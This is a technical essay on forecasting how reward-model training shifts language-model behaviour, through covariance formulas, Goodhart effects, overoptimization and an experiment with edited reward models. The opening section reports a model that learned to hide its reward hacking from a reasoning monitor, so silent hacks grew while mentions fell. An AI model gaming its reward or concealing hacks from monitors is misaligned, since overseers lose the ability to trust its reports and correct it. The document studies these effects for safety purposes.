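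The 61% drop is therefore a badly misleading measure of how often the model hacked, and a team that watched only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that hacking was disappearing. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from 89 to 80.

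The run was small and didn't feed into any production model. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The finding also fits earlier work by Baker and colleagues (2025), which Wang and colleagues cite for the point that a model penalized for a detected hack can learn to hide it.

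A forecaster could have noticed the problem in samples from the start of this run, when one hack in nine was already silent. They could have treated silent hacking as a separate feature and computed its covariance with the reward. This requires a detector that recognizes hacks from the solution, without relying on the model's written reasoning. The detector should be kept out of the reward during training, because otherwise the model may learn to evade it too.

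## Errors of the first-order forecast under strong selection

The first-order formula, θ × Cov(f, r), can get the size of a shift wrong, and sometimes its direction. This can happen even when the training algorithm adds no error, either because training reaches the tilted policy exactly or because the developer uses best-of-n. The covariance reflects all of the base policy's responses, but strong selection keeps mainly the few with the highest rewards, and those may be unlike the rest.

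### The second-order term

The linear forecast keeps the slope, Cov_θ(f, r), at its starting value. The first correction comes from how fast this covariance starts to change, which is the third joint central moment:

M₃ = E₀[(f − E₀[f]) × (r − E₀[r])²].

The forecast then becomes

shift in f ≈ θ Cov₀(f, r) + (θ²/2) M₃.

For a yes-or-no feature, M₃ equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average of (r − E₀[r])² over responses with the feature and its average over responses without it. A feature whose rewards are unusually scattered therefore ends up more common than the linear forecast predicts. The tilt can multiply the probability of its best responses many times over, but it can't push the probability of its worst ones below zero.

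If the feature and the reward are jointly normal, M₃ and all later terms are zero, and the linear forecast is exact at every θ. Otherwise, the second term divided by the first estimates the relative error. To keep it below 25%, we need

θ < |Cov₀(f, r)| / (2 |M₃|).

In the earlier example, 30% of answers end with a summary, and the reward is 1 for a summary. The covariance is 0.21 and M₃ is 0.084, so the limit is θ = 1.25. At that strength, the linear forecast is a rise of 26 percentage points, and the exact rise is 30.

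The rule fails when M₃ happens to be small. For length in the Great Wall example M₃ is exactly zero, so the rule allows any θ, yet the linear forecast for θ = 3 was 160 words too high. The error there starts with the third-order term,

(θ³/6) × (E₀[(f − E₀[f]) (r − E₀[r])³] − 3 Cov₀(f, r) Var₀(r)),

which is −20.8 θ³ words. It reaches a quarter of the linear term at θ = 1.1. A careful forecaster would compute both limits and use the smaller.

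With 16 responses to a prompt, the forecaster can get an unbiased estimate of M₃ by summing the 16 centered products and multiplying the sum by 16/(15 × 14). As with the covariance, the forecaster then averages the estimates over prompts. This estimate is noisier than the covariance because squaring the reward's deviation gives extreme rewards more influence.

### A forecast with the wrong sign

Suppose 10% of the answers to a prompt include a personal anecdote. The reward model gives 90% of these answers −1 and the other 10%, whose anecdotes are charming, +4. Answers without an anecdote score 0. The average reward for answers with an anecdote is −0.5, so the covariance between including an anecdote and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.045. The linear forecast is therefore that the share of answers with an anecdote will fall by 4.5 percentage points per unit of θ.

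The exact share of answers with anecdotes is 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9), where m = 0.9 exp(−θ) + 0.1 exp(4θ).

| θ | First order | Second order | Third order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 0.3 | 8.7% | 9.6% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% | 10.5% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 16.5% | 25.9% | 39.2% |

The share of anecdotes falls to a minimum of 9.6% near θ = 0.16 and rises past 10% again near θ = 0.30. By θ = 1, anecdotes are about four times as common as in the base policy, whereas under the linear forecast their share falls by nearly half. The charming anecdotes rise from 1% of answers under the base policy to 37% under the tilted policy.

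M₃ is 0.22 here, and the 25% rule would have limited the linear forecast to θ = 0.1. The second-order forecast predicts the reversal, but at θ = 0.41.

Under best-of-n, the share of anecdotes also falls at first and then rises. Best-of-n selects an anecdote if at least one of the n draws is a charming anecdote, or if all n are bad anecdotes, so the share is 1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ. It falls from 10% at n = 1 to 2.8% at n = 2, passes 10% again at n = 11, and reaches 14.9% at n = 16 and 47% at n = 64. The initial drop is much deeper than under the tilt because best-of-n uses only the ranking, and nine in ten anecdotes rank below every other kind of response.

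A pool of 16 base responses contains no charming anecdote 85% of the time, and in such a pool the anecdotes all look bad. Pools of 16 for 200 similar prompts would contain about 32 charming anecdotes, so the best-of-16 estimate, averaged over prompts, would usually show the rebound. The covariance estimated from the same responses would still be negative, because the true covariance is negative.

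Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case. Responses with the feature always score 1, and the others usually score 0 but occasionally score a large R. If the others average less than 1, a weak tilt makes the feature more common and a strong enough tilt makes it rarer. They also plot the rewards of 128 responses to each of three randomly chosen prompts, and the distributions are skewed to varying degrees. The skewness that makes a reversal possible therefore occurs in real rewards, though three prompts are too few to show how often it causes one.

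### Heavy-tailed rewards

No reward in the anecdote example exceeds 4, so the linear forecast holds for small θ. With heavy-tailed rewards, it may fail for every positive θ, however small. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. The average of exp(θr) is then infinite for every positive θ, so the tilted policy doesn't exist and the penalized objective has no maximum.

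*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any chosen reward and any positive KL bound, some policy has a mean reward above the first and a KL divergence from the base policy below the second. The proof raises the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds about c to the mean. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability rose. For a heavy tail, this product can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a high enough t.

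Suppose the chance that a reward exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1, so that the mean is 1.5. Raising the probability of rewards above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand increases the mean by about 15, to 16.5, at a KL of only 0.02 nats. The first-order relation between reward and √KL gives a gain of 0.17 at the same KL.

A proxy reward can be modeled as the sum of an answer's true quality and an error. If quality is light-tailed but the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies earn an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy, but are no better than it in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the error is independent of quality, the covariance between quality and the proxy equals the variance of quality, so a first-order forecast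 would predict an improvement in quality.

Their results on conditioning are closer to best-of-n, since keeping only responses above a high proxy score resembles picking the best of many. Suppose quality and error are independent, quality has a finite mean, and the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) with a sufficiently heavier tail than quality. Expected quality then returns to the base policy's mean as the threshold rises. If instead the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and quality has no upper bound, expected quality rises without limit. A similar theorem for light-tailed errors covers the exact tilt as β approaches zero.

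These guarantees for light tails all require independence, which real reward models seem to violate, according to Kwa and colleagues. Light tails alone are therefore only mildly reassuring.

They did find light tails in the reward models they examined. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Its scores for random token strings were more ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them for 1% of answers would move the policy by 13.35 nats but raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. This evidence comes from two small reward models, and a newer reward that combines, say, a test suite with a learned score could have quite different tails.

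### Gold rewards that rise and then fall

The classic measurements of this failure come from Gao and colleagues, who in 2022 used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labeled the comparisons on which they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Writing d for √KL, they found that the gold reward followed

d(a − bd) under best-of-n, and d(a − b log d) under reinforcement learning,

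where a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve is a linear term in √KL minus a quadratic one. It peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The linear term plays the part of the first-order forecast. The curve for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the origin, and Gao and colleagues note that it probably doesn't hold there, so it can't be used to check the forecast for small shifts.

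Both formulas were chosen after trying several, so a good fit is weaker evidence for them. But the best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested up to n = 60,000, so its values from 6 nats to about 10 were predicted in advance.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same gain or decline. Without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The relationship between gold reward and proxy reward was more similar across the two methods than the relationship between gold reward and KL. The KL at which quality peaks under best-of-n therefore poorly predicts where it will peak under reinforcement learning.

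The decline in gold reward is evidence of higher-order terms. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the expected gold reward would rise linearly with the proxy, with a slope equal to the gold reward's share of the proxy's variance. The covariance formula gives the same slope. Gold reward would grow more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Since it did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must violate these assumptions or that something else must be happening.

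The pattern also held in later work on methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods' win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model to pick the best of up to 512 answers from a small Llama model to reasoning questions. On grade-school math, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Penalizing answers unlike the model's typical ones cut the drop on math from 7.7 points to 1.5, but accuracy on BigBench-Hard still fell by 7.5 points. A pool of 16 answers can't reveal a decline that begins at a larger n.

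Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far the initial rise can continue given the data behind the proxy. In their simplified model, gold rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. At low K the bound is the familiar √KL curve. Beyond about log(pM) nats, further optimization can't help, because the comparisons contain too little information about which responses are best. The data limit grows very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%.

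The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992 under best-of-n, and within 0.001 of that under an exact tilt of the same responses. A fit to log M had an R² of 0.990, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the square-root form. The bound also levels off where real gold rewards often fall. A forecaster can still use it to estimate roughly where to stop extrapolating a rise in quality, although p is hard to know for real prompts.

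In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, a related theoretical paper, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) conclude that a reward model can have a small average error on base responses and still lead to a poor policy, because exponentiating the reward amplifies mild errors where rewards are high. In their model, this limits how small β can usefully be, and weighting the training data by an imperfect proxy narrows the useful range further.

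### How many samples exact reweighting needs

One remedy is to drop the series and estimate the exact formula from the pool by importance sampling. This works at any θ if the pool is large enough.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that large enough usually means about exp(KL). Let L be the KL divergence of the target from the base, and w the ratio of a response's target probability to its base probability. With n = exp(L + t) samples and known weights, the average error is at most

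(root mean square of f) × (e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log w > L + t/2)),

where the root mean square and the probability P are under the target. With only exp(L − t) samples, the estimate is likely to be badly wrong for some features. If log w stays close to its mean, L, the change from useless to accurate happens around exp(L). A version of the theorem covers estimates that also have to compute the normalizer from the samples, as here.

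At 5 nats, exp(L) is about 150 responses, and at 10 nats it is 22,000. These numbers are per prompt, because each prompt has its own normalizer. They are also too low. For normally distributed rewards, log w has a standard deviation of √(2L), and allowing for one standard deviation at 5 nats raises the requirement from 150 to about 3,500. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the error bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

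In the anecdote example, exp(L) is misleading because the weights don't concentrate. At θ = 1 the KL is 1.06 nats, so exp(L) is about three responses. But log w has a standard deviation of 1.95, because most responses have small weights and the charming anecdotes have very large ones. Chatterjee and Diaconis's separate theorem for estimating the probability of an event replaces L with the KL divergence of the target restricted to that event. For anecdotes this is 4.26 nats, or about 70 responses.

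Adding prompts doesn't correct the error caused by small pools. If the forecaster reweights 16 responses to each prompt at θ = 1 and averages the results, the expected estimate is 15% however many prompts there are, while the true share is 39%. Most pools lack a charming anecdote and give an estimate near 4%. Pools that have one give about 80%, but there are too few of them to raise the average to 39%.

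Checking the result for stability may not help. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the usual check, which estimates the variance from the same samples, will be satisfied by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however far apart the two distributions are. They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate if that average is below a threshold such as 1%. A pool of 16 can't meet this threshold, because its largest share is at least 6.25%. Even this check can wrongly accept an estimate. In their example, the target puts half its probability on one response that the sample will probably miss. Similarly, an anecdote pool with no charming answers has a largest share of about 6.6%, close to the 6.25% minimum.

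With 16 responses per prompt, exact reweighting is therefore reliable only for mild tilts, perhaps up to half a nat if the rewards look roughly normal. Aouad and colleagues could use much stronger tilts because they had 512 times as many responses per prompt.

### More terms, or more steps

Adding terms to the series requires no extra samples, and the second-order term is worth computing as a warning of error in the first-order forecast. But each further term depends on a higher power of the reward, so fewer responses determine its value. In the anecdote example, the charming 1% of answers account for two thirds of M₃.

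Beyond a certain θ, adding terms makes the forecast worse even if the forecaster knows every moment exactly. In the summary example, the series converges only below θ = 3.25. Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, find a similar limit in a solvable model of reward-based selection among k sampled predictions. Their expansion works when the selection is soft compared with the spread of the predictions. For best-of-k, they need extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. If the reward is badly misspecified, the model's error first falls and then rises as k grows, so a finite k is best.

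The forecaster can also approach the target in steps. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) recommends this tempering when there are too few samples to cover the full distance at once. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a tilt of θ = 3 is 4.5 nats from the base policy, but three steps of θ = 1 are 0.5 nats each. The forecaster measures the covariance at each stage and integrates these slopes over θ. For the anecdotes, the covariance is −0.045 at θ = 0, 0.205 at θ = 0.5 and 0.885 at θ = 1. Linear interpolation between these values gives a final share of 41%, close to the exact 39%.

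Fresh responses from the intermediate policies are hard to obtain. Resampling the original pool can't produce a response that the pool lacks, and soft best-of-n needs more base samples as the tilt grows. A checkpoint from partway through training provides fresh samples directly, but the team must first complete part of the run. The checkpoint still gives an earlier warning. At θ = 0.5, charming anecdotes are 7% of all answers, and a pool of 16 misses them 30% of the time, compared with 85% for a pool from the base model.

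### Behaviors too rare to sample

For a yes-or-no feature, it often takes less sampling to instruct a model to show the feature in some responses and avoid it in others. The tilt multiplies the odds of the feature by m₁/m₀, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(θr) from the exact penalty formula. The forecaster can estimate these averages from separate samples and needs the base policy's own samples only to estimate the feature's starting rate. Shapira and colleagues produced such samples by instructing a model to agree with the user in 64 responses and to correct the user in another 64.

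Responses written on instruction may differ from spontaneous ones. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the reward gap they measured could reflect a more encouraging style. If the starting rate is too low to measure, the odds calculation gives the factor by which the odds grow but not the final rate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the starting rate. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model responds with a harmful behavior, even if it never does so in testing. When the behavior is a specific text, they can compute this probability from the model's probabilities without sampling. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries to larger numbers of queries. If one query in n has a probability above Q(n), extreme value theory suggests that −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, and they fit the power to the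 ten highest values.

Let Q(n) be the probability of triggering the behavior that one query in n exceeds. Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in ten thousand. The base-10 logarithm of Q(n) then shrinks in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4, when n grows tenfold. If it shrinks by a third with each of the next two tenfold increases, Q(100,000) is about 1.7%, and we should expect at least one query in a deployment of 100,000 to trigger the behavior at least that often.

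When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They tested forecasts for at most three orders of magnitude more queries than the evaluation set contained. The method is sensitive to which queries happen to rank in the top ten, and it assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

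It also assumes that the model stays the same, so it extrapolates over queries and doesn't directly predict the effect of a stronger tilt. A forecaster could adapt the method by fitting the upper tail of the reward separately for responses with and without a feature, then using the fitted tails to predict the results of best-of-n at a large n. Jones and colleagues didn't test this, and it would work only if rewards thin out smoothly toward the top. It would fail for the anecdotes, because in most pools every anecdote scores −1, and a forecaster can't infer a +4 from identical low scores.

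## A controlled test on edited reward models

Wang and colleagues tested the covariance forecast by altering a reward model in eight controlled ways, forecasting the effect of each alteration, and then training a language model against all eight versions. They fixed the forecasts and the main analyses before the first run. This is the most direct test of the forecast so far, but it uses only one small language model.

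### Eight edits and a placebo

The language model is a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, had already trained it with RLOO for 600 steps against a proxy reward model of the same size, using the average of two larger reward models as the gold reward. The forecasting experiment starts from six policies trained this way, which differ only in random seed.

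These policies had already learned to format heavily. Their answers averaged about 500 tokens, with about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers. A closing summary appeared in 39% of answers and a list of resources in 3%. The experiment is therefore closer to changing the reward model partway through training than to starting from an unoptimized model.

The researchers changed how highly the reward model scores four features: headers (including bold text), list markers, closing summaries and resource lists. They retrained the proxy on its original 3,000 comparisons plus about 3,000 new pairs. In most of the new pairs, one response was a copy of the other with a single feature deleted. Each label gave the probability that the original was better. If the proxy scores a response one point above its copy without headers, the corresponding label is 0.73. To make headers more valuable,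 they added four points to this difference, which raises the label to 0.99. Subtracting four points instead lowers the label to 0.05.

They also retrained a placebo model on the same pairs, using the proxy's own labels. Any difference from the placebo comes from the changed labels, not from retraining itself.

Four features with two settings each make 16 combinations, and a fractional factorial design tests only eight of them. Here the setting for resource lists was high whenever an odd number of the other three were high. Each feature is then high in four models and low in four, and within each group of four every other feature is high exactly twice, so comparing averages can separate the four effects. However, the design can't distinguish some joint effects, such as an extra effect of raising headers and lists together and an extra effect of raising summaries and resource lists together.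 The low setting cut every feature except resource lists, which were too rare to reduce and kept their old value.

The researchers retrained the reward models to change the value of headers by 1.85 standard deviations of the reward, but on the starting policies' responses the value changed by only 0.45 to 0.87. They therefore based every forecast on measured scores.

Each starting policy was trained for 50 steps against the placebo. It then branched into nine runs of 200 steps, one per reward model, making 54 runs in total. All results are differences from the placebo run with the same starting policy.

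### Forecasting from prices

The researchers compared the covariance forecast with a price forecast, which is based on an older idea from economics. They defined the price of a feature as the average drop in reward when they deleted the feature from a response and kept every other character. For headers, for instance, they divided the drop by the number of headers deleted to get a price per header. The price forecast multiplies the change in each price by the within-prompt covariances between features, as in the response matrix.

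If an edit adds a fixed bonus for each header and each list marker and changes nothing else, the two forecasts are identical. They differ if the edit also changes the score of something without a price, or if the value of one feature depends on another. The original proxy already has the second problem, since headers and lists act as substitutes in it. The researchers measured this on 18,537 responses that contained both:

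| Deleted | Drop in proxy reward | Drop in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 0.174 | 0.313 |
| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 |

Deleting the list markers lowers the proxy reward by 0.028 if the headers stay. If the headers are already gone, it lowers the reward by 0.485 − 0.174 = 0.311, which is 11 times as much. A team that measures each feature by deleting it alone will therefore greatly underestimate how much formatting as a whole adds to the reward.

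Part of this may come from how the researchers edited the text. When they deleted both kinds of formatting, they also joined the lines of each list into a paragraph, which they didn't do when they deleted only one kind. The 0.485 may therefore include a penalty for the lost line breaks.

By contrast, deleting only the headers lowers the gold reward more than deleting all the formatting does. Deleting only the headers would widen the gap between proxy and gold reward by 0.139, while deleting all the formatting would narrow it by 0.269.

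### Headers, lists and length

Two of the eight edited reward models led to runaway length. Both increased the reward for summaries and reduced the reward for headers. By step 200, 48% and 30% of their responses reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, compared with 2% to 3% under the placebo. Under a rule fixed in advance, the main analysis excludes any reward model with more than 10% of responses at the limit, which leaves six. This exclusion did not favor the covariance, which explains about as much with all eight models included, while the forecast based on the reward for each feature does much worse. However, the main analysis leaves out runaway length, which is what a team would most want to catch.

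Six models and four features make 24 forecasts of direction. The researchers counted only the 20 that had the same sign at all six starting policies. The covariance forecast was right in 18 of these over steps 20 to 30, and the price forecast in 17. Both were right in all 20 over steps 160 to 200, so directions alone give no reason to prefer the covariance. Some directions were also easy to forecast, since training on a reward model that scores headers higher should produce more headers.

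The covariance forecast the size of the changes better than prices did. For headers, lists and length, the researchers fitted one κ per feature and calculated the share of the change explained, which is one minus the squared error divided by the squared change. At the end of training, the covariance explained 82% and prices explained 50%. The covariance also explained 82% with a single κ for all three features, so its success does not depend on fitting each feature separately.

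The table gives averages over the six starting policies, in within-prompt standard deviations of each feature.

| Features at the high setting | Headers: observed | Headers: covariance | Headers: price | Length: observed | Length: covariance | Length: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.45 | −0.54 | −1.13 | 1.28 | 0.62 | −0.47 |
| Lists, resources | −1.72 | −0.82 | −1.25 | 1.54 | 1.17 | −0.19 |
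| Headers, resources | 1.02 | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 0.22 |
| Headers, summaries | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| Headers, lists | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 2.01 | 1.67 | 0.46 |
| All four | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.40 |

Most of the difference comes from length, where the covariance explains 84% and the direct effects of features on reward explain 7%. A feature's direct effect is measured by deleting the feature and keeping the text, which is impossible for length, so the direct-effect forecast can predict changes in length only from length's covariance with formatting. Answers became longer under all six models, but this forecast wrongly predicted shorter answers for the two that reduced the reward for headers.

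The 84% is measured against a forecast of no change, which is easy to beat because length rose every time. Guessing the average rise of 1.23 standard deviations for every model would explain 87% of the squared changes in the table, compared with 91% for the covariance. The covariance correctly predicted that every edit would lengthen answers, which is far from obvious for an edit that makes formatting less valuable. It did only moderately well at predicting which edits would lengthen them most, with a correlation of 0.64 between the forecast and observed rises across the six models.

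### Where prices do as well or better

When length is excluded, the two methods perform about equally well. Prices explain 87% of the change in headers, and the covariance explains 71%. For lists, the figures are 66% and 91%. For the four features that can be deleted, with a κ for each, prices explain 75% of the change and the covariance explains 81%.

With one κ for all four features, prices do better, explaining 69% against 38%. The researchers, who had not planned this comparison, trace the result to resource lists, which are so rare that their fitted κ is 3.9, about a tenth of the values for headers and lists. A team should therefore not use a κ fitted on a common feature for a rare one.

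The forecast based on features' effects on reward also improves when it includes more features. The researchers estimated the effect of ordinary content by deleting one random sentence, and they planned to include it if any edit to the reward model changed it by more than 0.3. Two of the six edits did. Including it raised the share explained by this forecast from 50% to 73%, while the share explained by the covariance stayed at 82%.

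The amount of reward the model gives for each feature is therefore a reasonable basis for a forecast when the forecaster knows everything the edit affects. The covariance forecast needs a detector only for the features being forecast.

### GRPO and real replacements

The researchers repeated the experiment with GRPO on three of the starting policies. Their forecast, fixed in advance, divided each reward by its within-prompt spread. Of the 24 directions it forecast, 22 were stable, and it got all of those right. It explained 75% of the response at step 200, against 55% for prices. Dividing by the spread made little difference, since the ordinary covariance also explained 75% at step 200 and did better than the normalized covariance at one of the three starting policies.

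Implanted prices are convenient for an experiment, but teams more often replace a reward model with one trained on more data, so the researchers switched three of the starting policies to each of three new reward models: Qwen models trained on 20,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and a Llama model trained on 20,000. They kept each κ from the factorial runs, so the forecast predicted the size of the response to reward models that were not used in the fitting. It explained 66% of the response and got all seven stable directions right. With κ refitted on the new runs, the covariance explained 77% and prices explained 30%.

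This result is the most useful for a team that wants to use the method, because κ came from different edits. When the researchers later added the other three starting policies, the frozen forecast explained 74%. It badly missed one change under the Llama model, where the policy added about three times as many headers as forecast, perhaps because the forecast was small.

The Llama model may not have been an upgrade. Wang, Du and colleagues report that Llama reward models trained on 20,000 comparisons ranked 79.7% of held-out pairs correctly, about the same as the original proxy, while Qwen models trained on the same number reached 86.6%. The forecast therefore worked reasonably well for a change of model family as well as for an increase in data.

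### How far the policies moved

The fitted κ was 47 for headers, 41 for lists and 49 for length. The KL penalty weight was β = 0.005, so κ at the tilted optimum would be 1/β = 200. The features moved about a quarter as far as the first-order formula for the optimum implies.

To check whether the policies were still changing, the researchers trained three of them for 400 steps at each of three values of β, against the placebo and a reward model that gave more reward for headers and lists. They then fitted the combined number of headers and list markers with the leveling-off curve derived earlier for runs with a KL penalty.

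| β | Plateau (extra elements) | Time constant (steps) | Initial slope (per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

The initial slope hardly depends on β, as the theory requires. Quadrupling β reduced the plateau by a factor of 1.9 and the time constant by a factor of 2.5. Both would have fallen by a factor of four if training had approached the tilted optimum. The policies had stopped changing well short of that optimum.

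The researchers proposed the extra pull toward the starting policy after seeing these results. Its strength β₀ would need to be about 0.0065. The plateau should then fall by a factor of (0.01 + 0.0065)/(0.0025 + 0.0065) = 1.8, close to what they observed. This model has three free parameters and fits the curves about as well as six separately fitted ones.

The extra pull explains how the plateau depends on β better than it explains the small κ. At β = 0.005 it gives a κ of 1/0.0115 = 87, about twice the fitted values. The fits are also best for lists. For length, the curve explains at most 18% of the variation over time, so this experiment is not a reliable basis for predicting when length will level off.

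### The gap between proxy and gold reward

The researchers used the gold reward as the feature for forecasting quality. They also forecast the proxy reward minus the gold reward, which Wang, Du and colleagues call rent because it is reward that true quality does not justify. They measured this gap with the original proxy in every run to keep the scale the same.

Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranking of the six edits by their effect on the gap closely matched the observed ranking, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. For the gold reward, the correlation was 0.89. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for the gap had fallen to −0.77, so the observed order was largely the reverse of the forecast.

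| Features at the high setting | Forecast before scaling by κ | Change in gap, steps 20–30 | Change in gap, steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers, summaries | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Headers, resources | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| All four | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Headers, lists | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| None | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| Lists, resources | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

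The edit that raised lists and resource lists looked best before training and after 30 steps, but ended with the widest gap. A short trial run would have misled the team in the same way as the forecast, since the rankings observed at steps 25 and 200 also have a correlation of −0.77.

The early success concerns very small effects, since little has happened by that point in training. The six edits differ by about 0.05 standard deviations in the early window and by 0.23 at the end. The early agreement is still unlikely to be luck, because a random ordering of six items would give a correlation of at least 0.94 only 1 time in 120.

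Almost all of the later widening comes from lower gold reward; the proxy reward changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations under any edit. The measured features don't explain the widening. From the observed shifts in formatting, summaries, resource lists and length, the researchers calculated that the gap should have narrowed by 0.011 on average, but it widened by 0.118. The policies had changed in some other way that lowered the gold reward.

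As the early forecast predicted, all three real replacements narrowed the gap and raised gold reward at all three starting policies. The forecast order also still held at step 200. This is encouraging, but three items have only six possible orders, so a random order would match one time in six.

The researchers also applied the forecast to 13 reward changes from the earlier study, whose results they already knew. The rank correlation with the observed gap was 0.97 at step 100. Seven of the 13 were random audits, in which a response receives the gold reward instead of the proxy reward with probability p, minus a fine F for any part of the gap above a tolerance τ. The average change in reward from such an audit is

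Δr = −p × (gap + F × max(0, gap − τ)).

This always falls as the gap grows, so its covariance with the gap must be negative. Correctly predicting the direction for audits is therefore weak evidence for the method, though ranking the audits correctly is harder. For the gold reward, the correlation was only 0.40 across all 13 changes at step 100, and it was negative among the audits.

A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee better answers. In the earlier study, rare audits with severe fines cut the share of the proxy gain that wasn't matched by the gold reward from 41% to 20%. But independent judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 67.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% without audits. A team should therefore forecast quality directly and treat the gap as supporting information.

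### Unequal scales and distance from the start

One possible cause of the reversal was that the edited models' rewards had unequal spreads within each prompt, which act like different learning rates under RLOO. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives experimental evidence of this effect in models of up to 8 billion parameters, even after normalizing the overall scale of each reward model. In some of those experiments, training on a proxy with a larger spread led to better results than training on the true reward.

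Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the runs on three starting policies with the spreads made equal at the start. Ranking by the gap was now perfect early in training but still reversed late, with a correlation of −0.60. The late ranking was also reversed under GRPO, with a correlation of −0.83. Unequal scales were therefore not the main cause of the reversal, but equalizing them reduced the extra length under the three models whose spreads had been largest from 134 tokens to 68.

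The covariance also had a smaller advantage over prices in the equal-spread runs. It explained 66% of the change in features at the end, and prices explained 59%.

In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers found that the edits with the widest late gaps had also moved the policy furthest, as measured by the extra KL divergence from the branch point compared with the placebo. The rank correlation between this extra divergence and the late change in the gap was 0.89 in the main runs and 0.77 in both the equal-spread and GRPO runs. The policy moved furthest under the two models edited to reward headers less. Under one of them, it moved an extra 0.09 nats per token, or about 45 nats for a 500-token answer. Headers also fell two to three times as much as forecast under these two models.

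These three sets of runs use the same six edits, with at most a change of scale, and much the same starting policies, so they do not confirm the result independently. If one edit had an unusual side effect, it would appear in all three sets.

### Equal price rises and cuts

The pattern suggested that lowering the reward for a feature might have a larger effect than raising it. To test this, the researchers built two new reward models from the same pairs, one that raised the rewards for headers and lists and one that lowered them by the same amount. They equalized the reward models' spreads and trained three starting policies against each new model and the placebo, at β = 0.00125, 0.005 and 0.02. They fixed their hypotheses and forecasts, which included the extra pull β₀, before these 27 runs.

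The policy again moved further after the cut than after the rise at every β. At β = 0.02, formatting changed 1.27 times as much as forecast after the cut and 0.35 times as much after the rise. At β = 0.005, it changed about half as much as forecast in both cases. At β = 0.00125, every response under the cut ran to the length limit. Gold reward did not consistently fall as the policy moved further, so the test didn't support the proposed explanation for the widening gap.

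The assumption of an extra pull toward the starting policy, β₀, also failed in this test. The reward increase was consistent with a β₀ of 0.0029, less than half the earlier estimate, but the best estimate after the reward cut was zero. If finite steps or clipping created a general pull toward the starting policy, it should presumably slow movement in both directions. For now, β₀ is a convenient way to describe the effects of some reward increases, but it is not an established property of training.

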